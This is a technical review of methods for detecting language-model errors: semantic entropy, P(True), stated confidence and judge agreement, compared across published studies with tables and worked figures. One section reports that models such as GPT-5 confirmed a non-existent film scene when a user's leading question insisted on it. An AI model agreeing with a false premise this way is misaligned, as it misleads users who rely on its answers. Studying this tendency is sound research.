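| Embedding regression | the model's internal state and 400 marked questions | 0.687 |

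Embedding regression is a simple classifier trained to predict whether the model will answer correctly, using the model's final hidden state (its internal numerical representation of the text). Its scores fell further when the training questions came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, and it also had the best AURAC in Farquhar and colleagues' chart. The version that only counts samples did about as well as the full one, so token probabilities added little once the answers were grouped.

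### What the judge had already seen

The judge that scored 0.698 for P(True) was shown the sampled answers as well as the proposed one, so the score is not direct evidence that judging is inferior to sampling. The prompt listed all the sampled answers as "brainstormed" ideas, then gave the most probable one and asked whether it was true. Kuhn and colleagues used the same layout in 2023, also with poor results. Their example prompt, which comes from Kadavath and colleagues, asks who was the third president of the United States, lists James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington, and then asks whether James Monroe is right.

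This baseline therefore already contained the sampling information. A judge that did nothing except count how often the proposed answer appeared in the list would have reproduced sampling consistency. The actual judges had the list, marked examples and whatever they knew about the subject, and they still ranked answers less well than a fixed formula applied to the samples. They either read the list badly or let a poor opinion of their own override it. (The formula had some help, since GPT-3.5 did the grouping while models as small as 7 billion parameters had to read the raw list.)

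The result is thus evidence against asking models of this kind to interpret their own samples. It provides little evidence about whether a verdict formed without the samples would contain information that they lack. Testing this would require showing the judge only the question and one answer, then checking whether its verdict improves a prediction that already uses semantic entropy. A signal with an AUROC of 0.698 could clearly improve that prediction if its mistakes fell on different questions from those of semantic entropy, or not improve it at all if it was just a noisier version of the entropy.

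One condition in the 2024 study comes closer to a bare judgement. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and extracted 150 factual claims, 45 of them false. For a "self-check" baseline, they showed GPT-4 each claim in context, without any regenerated answers, and asked if it was likely to be true. Semantic entropy beat this baseline on both AUROC and AURAC. However, yes-or-no answers give only two levels of confidence, so many claims tie, and 45 errors is a small sample for ranking methods.

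Farquhar and colleagues take their results to mean that models are better at knowing what they don't know than Kadavath and colleagues had argued, but that they "don't know they know" it. On this reading, the spread of a model's answers contains information that the model does not report when asked. They also found that P(True) improved with model size and thought it might become more competitive in very capable models.

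### Why the method suits confabulations

Semantic entropy is high when the answers vary, so it picks up confabulations but, like any count of matching samples, misses repeated errors.

The test sets contain both confabulations and repeated errors, so Farquhar and colleagues call their figures a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations. If a quarter of the wrong answers were repeated errors, and semantic entropy did no better than chance on those, an overall AUROC of 0.79 would imply about 0.89 on the confabulations. Farquhar and colleagues did not measure the actual proportion of repeated errors.

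Farquhar and colleagues argue indirectly that confabulations are a main category of error. Embedding regression can in principle detect any kind of mistake, yet it scored lower than semantic entropy, which detects only confabulations. But the regression classifier was trained on 400 questions and may have had too little data, which weakens the argument.

### Errors in grouping

The grouping step can wrongly merge answers or wrongly separate them. Farquhar and colleagues found a case in which the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which organ encephalitis inflames. In another case, it separated answers that gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 from those that said 1 October 1998, so the entropy was high even though the model was not really uncertain.

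The result can also depend on the order of the samples. Suppose the entailment model matches A with B and B with C, but not A with C. If A comes first, B joins it and C starts a new group, which gives an entropy of 0.64 nats. If B comes first, A and C both join it and the entropy is zero. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge the problem but say it was not noticeable in practice.

*A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models* (Liu, 2025) treats each verdict of the grouping model as random, with one probability of "same" for texts that share a meaning and another for texts that don't. The method compares all pairs of texts and applies spectral clustering, a standard way to find clusters in a noisy network. If the groups are balanced and the error rate is fixed, the error in the entropy due to grouping shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of texts.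 This guarantee is of limited use with ten samples, and the method requires the number of groups, or an estimate of it, in advance.

The grouping model is not standardized either. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, keeps the two-way rule but uses a different entailment model from some earlier implementations. Semantic entropy scores in different papers may therefore come from somewhat different measurements.

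### How many samples, and at what temperature

A small sample can miss disagreement among a model's answers. If the answers to a question have three possible meanings, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, two samples will agree 46% of the time, five will all agree 8% of the time, and ten will all agree 0.6% of the time. The counting version of semantic entropy is zero whenever all the samples agree. With two samples, it averages 0.37 nats for this question, compared with a true value of 0.90.

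Kuhn and colleagues found no significant gain beyond ten samples, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest that about five are plenty. They estimate that the method, including the comparisons, takes around ten times as much compute as a plain answer. A single yes-or-no verdict on one answer would take far less compute, so it could be worth having even if it were no more accurate.

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, reduced the number of samples needed by using a Bayesian estimator. It starts with a prior distribution over how probability is divided among the meanings and updates it with each sample. It also uses the fact that a meaning's probability must be at least the sum of the probabilities of the distinct texts sampled for it. Even a single sample is therefore informative, because if its text has a probability near 1, the entropy must be close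 to zero. The estimator draws more samples for questions on which its entropy estimate is still uncertain. It needed 59% as many samples as the 2024 method to reach the same AUROC.

Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and it changes the quantity being measured. For one-token answers with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The entropy drops from 0.90 to 0.59 nats, although the model is unchanged. Kuhn and colleagues got the best AUROC at a temperature of 0.5, which balanced the variety of answers against their accuracy. At 1.5, the samples were often nonsensical, and the accuracy of grouping them by meaning fell to 61%. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and did not find the method particularly sensitive to such details.

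### Long answers, and a shortcut

Two paragraphs almost never entail each other, so semantic entropy can't be applied to them directly. Resampling each sentence doesn't work well either, because the samples can vary for reasons unrelated to uncertainty about the facts. For example, one version of a biography may continue with the person's family and another with their career.

For the GPT-4 biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a longer procedure. A model split the text into claims and, for each claim, wrote six questions that the claim could answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times. For each question, the researchers computed the entropy of these answers together with the original claim, then averaged it over the six questions. Writing the questions was the main source of errors, since some questions missed the point of the claim.

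Semantic entropy probes avoid resampling when the system is in use. Kang and colleagues describe them as simple classifiers that learn to predict from a model's hidden state whether semantic entropy is high or low. Training still requires samples, and *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) uses ten per question at temperature 1. Nobody has to mark answers as right or wrong, but because the probe is trained to predict semantic entropy, even one that does so perfectly will miss the errors semantic entropy misses, those the model repeats across samples.

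### Labels that favour some methods

Many studies have marked answers as right or wrong with ROUGE, which measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares ROUGE with marking by GPT-4o-mini. Its human study covered 200 answers, chosen to include many on which the two methods disagreed. GPT-4o-mini's marks agreed fairly well with the human ones (0.723 on the study's agreement score), while ROUGE's hardly agreed with them (0.142). The choice of answers makes ROUGE look worse than it would on typical ones. Kuhn and colleagues had found ROUGE 96% accurate on TriviaQA, where their models gave very short answers.

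Which detector performs best depends on the choice of labels. The table gives average AUROCs over TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SQuAD for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Perplexity comes from an answer's token probabilities, and EigenScore measures how much the model's internal states vary between samples.

| Model and marking | Semantic entropy | Entropy without grouping | Perplexity | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
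| Llama, ROUGE | 0.751 | 0.547 | 0.715 | 0.763 |
| Llama, GPT-4o-mini | 0.760 | 0.617 | 0.725 | 0.686 |
| Mistral, ROUGE | 0.782 | 0.679 | 0.737 | 0.817 |
| Mistral, GPT-4o-mini | 0.712 | 0.633 | 0.570 | 0.656 |

EigenScore scores higher than semantic entropy with ROUGE labels but clearly lower with the better labels. Of the four methods, semantic entropy's score drops least with the better labels, although it still falls by 0.07 on Mistral.

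Semantic entropy's lead depends partly on the prompt. When the prompt included five example answers, the AUROC of ungrouped entropy on Llama rose from 0.617 to 0.759 under the GPT-4o-mini labels, while semantic entropy scored 0.773, slightly below perplexity at 0.784. *The Illusion of Progress* points out that the examples standardise the format of the replies, and grouping answers by meaning makes less difference when a model has fewer ways to phrase them. On Mistral, semantic entropy remained well ahead, at 0.732 against 0.645 for perplexity. The same study found that simple statistics of answer length could rival semantic entropy, so length is a sensible baseline for any new signal, including agreement.

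### How far the 2024 ranking has held

Ciosek and colleagues reran the 2024 protocol with some bugs removed from the code that generated the data. They used Llama 2 7B from the original study and two newer models, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral Small 24B. These are AUROCs averaged over four of the original five datasets, with the counting version of semantic entropy:

| Model | P(True) | Semantic entropy, 2 samples | Semantic entropy, 5 samples |
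|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

Semantic entropy's performance barely changes from one model to the next, whereas P(True) ranges from slightly worse than chance to nearly as good as semantic entropy. On all four datasets with Mistral Small, P(True) beat two-sample semantic entropy but lost to the five-sample version. The two-sample comparison favors P(True), however, because its prompt probably listed more than two sampled answers, as Ciosek and colleagues used the 2024 procedure for it.

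The judge in the experiments of Kang and colleagues may have had no such help. They describe P(True) as asking the model whether its response is correct, and mention no list of samples. They tested Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and GSM8K, and on claims from long biographies. The AUROCs were:

| Model and task | Semantic entropy | P(True) | Verbalized confidence |
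|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.799 | 0.727 | 0.759 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 0.699 | 0.654 | 0.579 |
| Llama 3 8B, biographies | 0.682 | 0.670 | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.836 |
| GPT-4o-mini, GSM8K | 0.735 | 0.833 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o-mini, biographies | 0.681 | 0.658 | 0.717 |

For Llama, semantic entropy still does better on the two sets of short questions. On each task with GPT-4o-mini, one of the two ways of asking the model beats semantic entropy, but which one varies. P(True) leads by almost 0.10 on the maths problems but trails on the other two tasks.

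The 2024 result for classifiers trained on hidden states has not held up well either. SAPLMA, a small neural network classifier of this kind, scored 0.850 on TriviaQA and 0.815 on GSM8K with Llama 3 8B, far above semantic entropy, but it fell behind on the biographies, with 0.651. Embedding regression may therefore have scored low in 2024 more because of that particular classifier and its training data than because the hidden states lacked information.

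Semantic entropy has outperformed P(True) most reliably in small open models, which are weak judges. The most capable models in these re-evaluations, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Small, are far behind the systems of 2026. If judging keeps improving as models become more capable while semantic entropy performs no better, the 2024 ranking may already be reversed for current models on some tasks, but these experiments do not test that.

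## Asking the model: P(True) and verbalized confidence

A judging prompt can produce a graded confidence in two ways. A program can read P(True) from the model's output probabilities, or the prompt can ask for verbalized confidence, usually a number that the model writes in its reply.

### Reading P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues show the model a question and a proposed answer, followed by the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and look at the probability of each label coming next. Suppose the model gives 0.72 to (A), 0.18 to (B) and the remaining 0.10 to other text. Rescaling the two labels to add up to 1 gives

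P(True) = 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) = 0.80

An answer is accepted, or judged "True", when its P(True) exceeds a threshold, usually one half. The verdict therefore doesn't distinguish an answer at 0.51 from one at 0.99.

The method needs token probabilities, which users of many deployed systems can't see. It also works poorly when a model reasons before it replies. By the time such a model writes its verdict, the reasoning has often settled the matter, so the last token has a probability near 0 or 1 that reflects only one line of reasoning. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes a similar problem with the probabilities of answers, since a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread along the whole reasoning trace. A more suitable definition averages over the traces the model might have produced:

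P(True) = Σ over reasoning traces of P(trace) × P("True" | trace)

One can estimate this average by asking for a verdict n times and taking the share that are "True". If the real value is p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for p = 0.8 is 0.13 with nine verdicts and 0.04 with a hundred. Each verdict needs fresh reasoning, so nine verdicts may take about as much compute as nine more answers. P(True) then saves little compute over sampling, and a fair test would compare it with the uncertainty estimate those extra answers would have given.

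### The experiments of 2022

Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on four language models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The models had been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. The tasks were answering trivia questions, doing arithmetic, solving school maths problems, writing Python functions and supplying a missing word in a passage (Lambada).

The 52B model was well calibrated when judging answers written by people, except at the extremes, where it was overconfident. These answers came from a large collection of multiple-choice questions, and each was either the correct option or a random wrong one. The model had more difficulty judging its own answers. With a fixed, general-purpose prompt, P(True) tended to lie near 0.5 and was poorly calibrated, although it still separated right answers from wrong ones. Adding twenty marked examples from the same task made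 it reasonably calibrated. The examples improved AUROC much less, so their main effect resembled the recalibration a developer can do afterwards with some marked answers.

Larger models were better judges in almost every case. Kadavath and colleagues also compared each model's overall accuracy with its accuracy on answers with a P(True) above one half. The gap widened with model size, and they concluded that judging improves faster than generating. The gap is weak evidence for this because it also depends on how often the model is right. For example, if a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and 5% of all answers are right, then 17% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 12 points. If 40% of all answers are right, 73% of those accepted by the same judge are right, a gain of 33 points. The rise in AUROC with model size is better evidence that the judges improved.

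Brier scores had the opposite problem. The small models got almost everything wrong on code and maths, so they could score well by giving every answer a P(True) near zero.

P(True) improved further on the short-answer tasks when the prompt listed five of the model's own samples, including the one to be judged. Combining this list with the twenty marked examples gave the best Brier scores. But the model can count how often an answer appears in the list, so the score depends on both judging and sampling, and the improvement isn't evidence that the model had information beyond what was in its samples. The list helped less with code and worked maths solutions, perhaps because long answers rarely match closely enough to be counted as the same.

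Code also provided an example of a problem with sampling that judging can avoid. Kadavath and colleagues tried to predict which problems each model could solve from how varied its programs were, without grouping the programs by meaning. The predictions got worse as the models got larger, because a capable model writes many different correct programs. Judging a single program can avoid this problem because the judgment doesn't depend on whether other samples resemble it.

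### How readily judges accept answers

A judge can have high accuracy and still miss most mistakes. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 commercial and open models to check feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Human experts had marked the feedback from six of those models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

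Accuracy hid the problem because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that accepted exactly 96% of valid feedback and rejected exactly 25% of invalid feedback would be correct 91% of the time, while one that accepted everything would be correct 92.5% of the time. For a yes-or-no verdict, AUROC is the average of those two rates, so the first judge would score about 0.6.

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite tendency. Eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters checked their own solutions to maths, science and common-sense problems, then revised those they judged wrong. A single check rejected 68.3% of wrong answers but also a third of right ones. As a result, revision made 10.9% of the initially right answers wrong and corrected only 6.2% of the initially wrong ones.

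Samanta and colleagues also tried nine checks per answer with three rules for rejecting it. The table adds the AUROC of each verdict, calculated from the two rates.

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code feedback: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% | 0.69 |
| Code feedback: reject if 4 of 14 models object | 95.5% | 30.9% | 0.63 |
| Own solutions: one check | 66.9% | 68.3% | 0.68 |
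| Own solutions: reject if any of nine checks objects | 30.9% | 94.6% | 0.63 |
| Own solutions: reject if most of nine object | 69.9% | 70.2% | 0.70 |
| Own solutions: reject only if all nine object | 94.6% | 34.7% | 0.65 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught more invalid feedback than any other single judge in Jain and colleagues' study, but it also accepted the smallest share of valid feedback. The three rules for nine checks involve the same tradeoff within one method, because they amount to three thresholds on an estimated P(True). Raising the threshold catches more wrong answers but also rejects more right ones. The best threshold depends on how harmful it is to accept a wrong answer compared with rejecting a right one.

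The number of checks, out of nine, that accept an answer carries more information than a pass or fail at any one threshold. Joining the three operating points into a curve gives the count an AUROC of roughly 0.76, compared with 0.68 for a single check. The figure is approximate because each rule ran its own cycle of revisions and so judged somewhat different answers. The count adds information because the verdicts differ systematically between answers. If every check had the same independent 66.9% chance of accepting a right answer, only 2.7% of right answers would pass all nine, but 30.9% did.

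The same consistency limits how much repeated checks can help. About 5% of the wrong answers passed all nine checks, whereas about 0.003% would have passed if the mistakes had been independent. More verdicts give a more precise estimate of P(True), but if the model consistently judges a wrong answer to be correct, that estimate will settle near 1.

### Judging its own text

A model that judges its own answer relies on the same probabilities that produced the answer. Kadavath and colleagues observe that models tend to find their own samples more plausible, and give two possible reasons why these samples are hard to judge. The model may be overconfident about them, or they may lie close to the border between what it considers valid and invalid. Nothing in the prompts for these tests identifies the answer as the model's own.

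Their cross-checks at least partly support the second reason. Answers from smaller models were easier to classify for judges of every size, including the small models. If favouritism were the only cause, a small model's answers would be hard for that model in particular to classify. A simpler explanation is that small models make cruder mistakes.

Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, tested five newer commercial models. Each model wrote two true and two false statements per film for about a thousand films, and all five then judged the statements without seeing the true/false labels. The models did the same for a thousand novels. Excluding "I don't know" replies, GPT-5 agreed with 98.9% of its own labels for films but 85% to 96% of the other models' labels. In eight of the ten sets of statements, the model that wrote the statements agreed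 with their labels most often.

Shared beliefs between the model as writer and as judge would produce this pattern, though it may also reflect a preference for its own text. If a model wrongly believes that a character dies, it can write the death as a truth and later confirm it, and the test counts this as a success because the labels come from the model that wrote the statements. The model also wrote the false statements as deliberate lies, which it should recognise more easily than its honest mistakes. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would reject a wrong answer it had given in good faith.

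### Sensitivity to wording

Dutta and colleagues also show how much a leading question can affect what a model confirms. After some conversation about a film, the user asked, "what about the scene with the Hitler reference?" They estimate that about 12% of the films mention Hitler. GPT-5 confirmed such a scene in 46% of the films, and in 68% after a second prompt that insisted on it. The rate rose from 50% to 56% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 8% to 9% for Claude Opus 4. An automated grader marked the replies and made some errors, but the differences between models are much too large for those errors to explain.

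These conversations invited the models to elaborate on a false premise, which is a harsher test than a neutral "True or False" question, but they still show that a model's agreement depends partly on the user. A low rate of agreement doesn't prove accuracy. Claude Opus 4 agreed 8% of the time, which is below the estimated share of films that do mention Hitler, so it probably denied some real references.

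The choice of options also matters. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one option in a multiple-choice question with "none of the above", their models chose it too rarely, and both accuracy and calibration got worse. Including examples in the prompt did not fix this.

### Asking for a number

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical prompt for verbalized confidence. The model gives an answer and then a score from 0 to 10, where 0 means no belief in the answer and 10 means it must be true. Dividing the score by ten puts it on the same scale as a probability. With other prompts, the model gives a percentage or a phrase such as "moderately confident".

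The meaning of a stated confidence depends on when the model is asked for it. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence stated before any reasoning, which can only estimate whether the model will solve the problem, from confidence stated after the answer, which can take that answer into account and so is a judgement of it. The first is close to P(IK), the model's probability that it knows the answer.

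A stated confidence is also sampled text. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports that it varies even among sampled replies whose answers mean the same thing. The confidence stated in one reply may therefore be a poor estimate of the model's usual confidence, and averaging over several replies requires the repeated sampling that asking the model would otherwise avoid.

Verbalized confidence scores tend to cluster near the top of the scale. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, smaller models without instruction tuning (training to follow requests) often wrote 8 or 10 regardless of the question. This is partly because the models imitate the examples in the prompt. When the example answers had very high scores, the models' scores fell mostly between 8 and 10, and when the examples all had the same score, the models' scores also varied less. Instruction-tuned models often reported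 higher confidence than their untuned counterparts, but the study doesn't identify which part of their training caused this.

Bunched confidence scores harm the ranking of answers as well as the calibration. Suppose a model only writes 9 or 10, and gives 30% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones a score of 10. Its AUROC is 0.6, because most pairs of one right and one wrong answer are tied, and recalibration can't break the ties.

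A remark placed before the question can also change the confidence a model states. Zhang and colleagues tested remarks that praised the model, criticised it or had nothing to do with the task. The average stated confidence was 8.43 without a remark, 8.81 after praise, 8.61 after criticism and 8.65 after an irrelevant remark. The correlation between stated confidence and the model's internal probabilities fell from 0.27 without a remark to between 0.13 and 0.18 with one. Telling the model to report its actual output probabilities made no significant difference.

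### Early hopes for stated confidence

Researchers became interested in stated confidence in 2023 because training from human feedback seemed to have left models' internal probabilities poorly calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues had already seen this in a model trained to be helpful and harmless. They largely corrected it by raising the temperature to 2.5, but this requires access to the probabilities. With two options, that temperature would turn a probability of 0.99 into 0.86.

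Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that when ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude were asked to state their confidence, the stated confidence was typically better calibrated than the model's conditional probabilities. They tested this on TriviaQA, on science questions and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Using stated confidence often cut the expected calibration error by half, though the remaining error can still be large.

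Xiong and colleagues were more sceptical in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023). *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) summarises the early work as showing that better prompts don't reliably remove overconfidence, that results depend on wording, and that combining stated confidence with repeated sampling can help. The two 2023 findings are compatible, because stated confidence can be too high and still be better calibrated than badly distorted internal probabilities.

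### Stated confidence against internal signals in 2026

In an August 2026 study of 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model's stated confidence follows its other signals. On eight tasks with a fixed list of options, they compared stated confidence with the probability of the chosen option. The correlation across individual questions averaged only 0.135.

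Comparing averages would have made the two measures seem much more closely related. The correlation was 0.48 when each point was the mean for one combination of model, task and prompt. Much of that correlation arose because instruction-tuned models had higher values on both measures. Among instruction-tuned models alone, the correlation was about zero.

Instruction-tuned models had a slightly higher average correlation within tasks than untuned models (0.172 against 0.118), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. But their stated scores were clearly worse calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.287 against 0.191. The correlation fell from 0.340 for Qwen2.5 to 0.218 for the newer Qwen3, whose scores were more tightly bunched.

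On two tasks with free-form answers, the comparison was with semantic entropy from five samples, with the sign reversed so that a positive correlation means agreement. These are averages over ten models of each type:

| Models | CoQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Without instruction tuning | −0.03 | 0.19 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.08 | 0.40 |

On trivia questions, tuned models tended to report less confidence when their answers varied more. Reported confidence was almost unrelated to this variation on CoQA, whose questions refer to a supplied passage.

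Two features of the method may have lowered these figures. The printed formula for semantic entropy gives every group of answers equal weight, as in the 2023 version that Farquhar and colleagues later corrected. The example answers in the prompts also had random confidence scores, so a model that learned from them would have learned that the score is unrelated to the answer.

A weak correlation between stated confidence and the model's probabilities could mean that stated confidence contains information about correctness that the probabilities lack, in which case combining the two could help, or that it is mostly noise. In a small test with GPT-4.1-nano, Zhang and colleagues took 16 samples per question and weighted each vote by its stated score. Accuracy rose from 73.1% with a plain majority vote to 78.3%, which suggests that the scores contain some useful information. But the plain vote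 used a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, so the change of prompt may account for part of the gain.

### Reasoning models

None of those 30 models was tested as a reasoning model. Stated confidence looks more competitive when long reasoning makes token probabilities hard to interpret. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* evaluates Gemini Flash 3, GPT-OSS-120B and the reasoning versions of Qwen 235B and Kimi K2 on difficult factual and expert-level questions. In these models, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than a signal based on log-probabilities in four of seven comparisons, whereas in ordinary models the log-probability signal had always done better.

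However, in both types of model, the stated confidence was more closely tied to whether the model would commit to an answer than to whether the answer was right. This seriously limits its use for detecting errors, because a model that is ready to submit a wrong answer will tend to report high confidence in it.

Training can reduce the overconfidence considerably. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) builds on the observation that a linear classifier reading a reasoning model's hidden state as it answers is well calibrated on factual questions, even when the model's stated confidence is far too high. Further training teaches the model to state the classifier's estimate. For Qwen3-14B, this reduced the expected calibration error from 0.178 to 0.024 on questions like those used in training, and from 0.542 to 0.113 on other kinds. Anyone using the model on unfamiliar questions would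 still need to allow for an average error of about 11 percentage points.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) uses rewards that penalise confident errors after the reasoning is complete. The model then gave low confidence for most of its remaining errors, without losing accuracy. This result is more informative than a lower calibration error alone, because a model can also achieve that by always giving the same number, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) warns.

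### When the two numbers differ

P(True) and the model's stated confidence can differ for the same answer. A model might assign 0.6 to "True" but write "95%" when asked for its confidence, because P(True) is a probability over two labels and the stated number is text that training has made likely. They may also be based on different information, since a stated confidence usually follows the model's reasoning in the same reply, while the prompt for P(True) often contains only the question and the finished answer.

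In Kang and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o-mini, P(True) did much better than stated confidence on maths problems but worse on trivia. So if a test finds that one of them isn't useful, the other still might be.

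## When agreement can add information, and how to test it

Agreement adds information to another confidence signal only if correctness still depends on agreement among answers with the same value of that signal. For example, if a model judges an answer correct exactly when most of its samples contain that answer, the judgment adds nothing to a count of the samples, even if it predicts correctness well.

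Information theory makes this precise. Let C be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, let S be the other signal, such as sampling consistency, and let A be the measure of agreement. H(C | S) is the average uncertainty about C, in bits, that remains for someone who knows S. The information that A adds is the conditional mutual information

I(C; A | S) = H(C | S) − H(C | S, A)

It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when right and wrong answers with the same S have the same distribution of A. Its value depends on which signal S is, so agreement can add a lot of information to one signal and none to another.

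### Adding to P(True)

Acceptance adds no information to a P(True) that comes from the same prompt. If acceptance means a P(True) above one half, it is only a coarser version of P(True). If the model instead samples its verdict, then among answers with a P(True) of 0.8, it randomly replies "True" to 80% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones, so the reply can't separate them.

More verdicts from that prompt help only when P(True) isn't known exactly, as with reasoning models, and then only by improving the estimate of it. A verdict from a different prompt has its own P(True) and might add new information.

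Top-choice match and score correlation can add information to P(True) because they use the other candidates. If a question has one right answer and the judge gives the proposed answer 0.8, that score is more reassuring when the best rival scores 0.1 than when it scores 0.9, but P(True) is 0.8 in both cases. These measures also use the generator's scores, so a gain over P(True) may come only from sampling consistency. To rule this out, one has to hold both P(True) and sampling consistency fixed. The measures also need more than one distinct candidate. If the candidates are the model's own samples and all the samples agree, there is only one candidate, so the top choices match automatically and the correlation is undefined.

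### Adding to sampling consistency

Take 1,000 answers that each appeared in the same share of samples, say nine out of ten, and suppose that 800 of them are right. Sampling consistency can't rank these answers, and the best confidence it can give is 0.8 for every one. A judge then accepts 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones:

| Verdict | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
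| Accepted | 720 | 120 | 85.7% |
| Rejected | 80 | 80 | 50% |

Changing the confidence to 0.857 for accepted answers and 0.5 for rejected ones lowers the Brier score from 0.160 to 0.143. The remaining uncertainty falls from 0.722 to 0.657 bits, so the verdict adds 0.065 bits. Discarding the 160 rejected answers cuts the error rate from 20% to 14.3% but also removes 80 correct ones.

A judge that accepts 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones changes neither the Brier score nor the uncertainty. It still agrees with the generator 90% of the time, compared with 84% for the informative judge. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites a related finding from a large evaluation of model judges, in which raw agreement overstated the judges' chance-corrected ability to discriminate.

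Consistent answers still include many errors that a judge could catch. In the audit *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1's majority answer was wrong in 48% of the cases where at least 80% of its samples agreed.

A judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well it separates answers of equal consistency. Shu (2026), in *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, drew seven answers per problem from one model and marked each as right or wrong. One of these seven votes was then swapped for the mark of an extra call, usually to another model. The swap can change the majority only when the vote is 4 to 3. Let q be the share of these close votes in which four answers are right, and let a₃ and a₄ be the accuracy of the extra call when three or four are right. The change in accuracy on close votes is then

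4/7 × [ (1 − q) × a₃ − q × (1 − a₄) ]

When three of the seven votes are right, the swap helps if it removes a wrong vote and the extra call is right. When four are right, the swap hurts if it removes a right vote and the extra call is wrong. The formula does not include the extra call's overall accuracy.

On programming problems, GPT-4.1-mini was right 87% of the time overall but only 36% of the time on close votes, and adding its vote lowered accuracy on them by 24.5 points. That estimate is rough because it comes from 14 close votes on nine problems. On maths problems with GPT-4o-mini as the main model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash remained 86% accurate on close votes and raised accuracy by 24.2 points. The procedure needs the true answers to mark the votes, so it is a diagnostic and not a usable voting method. In another of Shu's set-ups, a loss of 11.2 points shrank to 0.9, which was not significant,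 when the votes were for actual answers instead of "right" or "wrong".

When the extra call went to GPT-4o-mini itself, its accuracy fell from 65% overall to 44% on close votes. A drop like this is unavoidable, because if three or four samples in seven are right, another sample from the same model should be right about half the time. A judge that works like one more sample will therefore look fairly accurate overall but add almost no information beyond the vote count.

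### Recognition and recall

When a question has only one right answer and one way to word it, judging would add nothing to sampling for a perfectly coherent model. Rodriguez and colleagues describe such a model as an idealised agent that draws a belief about which answers are right and then picks an answer that fits the belief. If every belief marks exactly one answer as right, the agent generates that answer whenever it draws that belief. Its chance of generating an answer therefore equals P(True), the probability it assigns to that answer being right, which a large enough sample would already reveal.

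An answer's share of samples and its judged probability of being correct can differ when a question has several right answers. Asked to name a noble gas, a model might say helium in 40% of samples because it is unsure which elements are noble gases, or because it is sure of all seven and has to pick one. If the judge gives helium a probability near 1 in the second case and much lower in the first, its judgment adds information that the share of samples doesn't provide. Grouping samples by meaning doesn't distinguish the two cases, because helium and neon are different answers.

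On questions with one right answer, agreement can add information only if the model is incoherent in some way, so that judging draws out knowledge that generating doesn't. People show a similar difference between recall and recognition, as when someone can't think of a name but picks it out of a list. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the difference may be larger in language models, since judging is a choice between two replies, while generating builds the answer token by token from the whole vocabulary.

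They tracked this gap, which they call the factual generation-verification gap, through training. They trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 150 invented facts, each paraphrased in ten sentences. After every pass through the sentences, the models answered questions about the facts and judged proposed answers. Neither format appeared in the training data. The models consistently learned to judge answers before they learned to generate them, and for a while a model could judge well above chance while producing almost no right answers. The gap usually closed with more training. It reopened when the models went on to learn unrelated facts, because their accuracy at generating answers collapsed while their accuracy at judging them declined slowly and settled at a higher level.

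Commercial models show a similar pattern on real facts from 2002 to 2024. Davidson and colleagues asked them about closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers, chosen because their coverage differs. The models could neither produce nor judge facts with little coverage. With more coverage, they could judge the facts but not reliably produce them, and with the most coverage they could do both. A model's judgments are therefore most likely to add information about facts it has half learned or partly forgotten.

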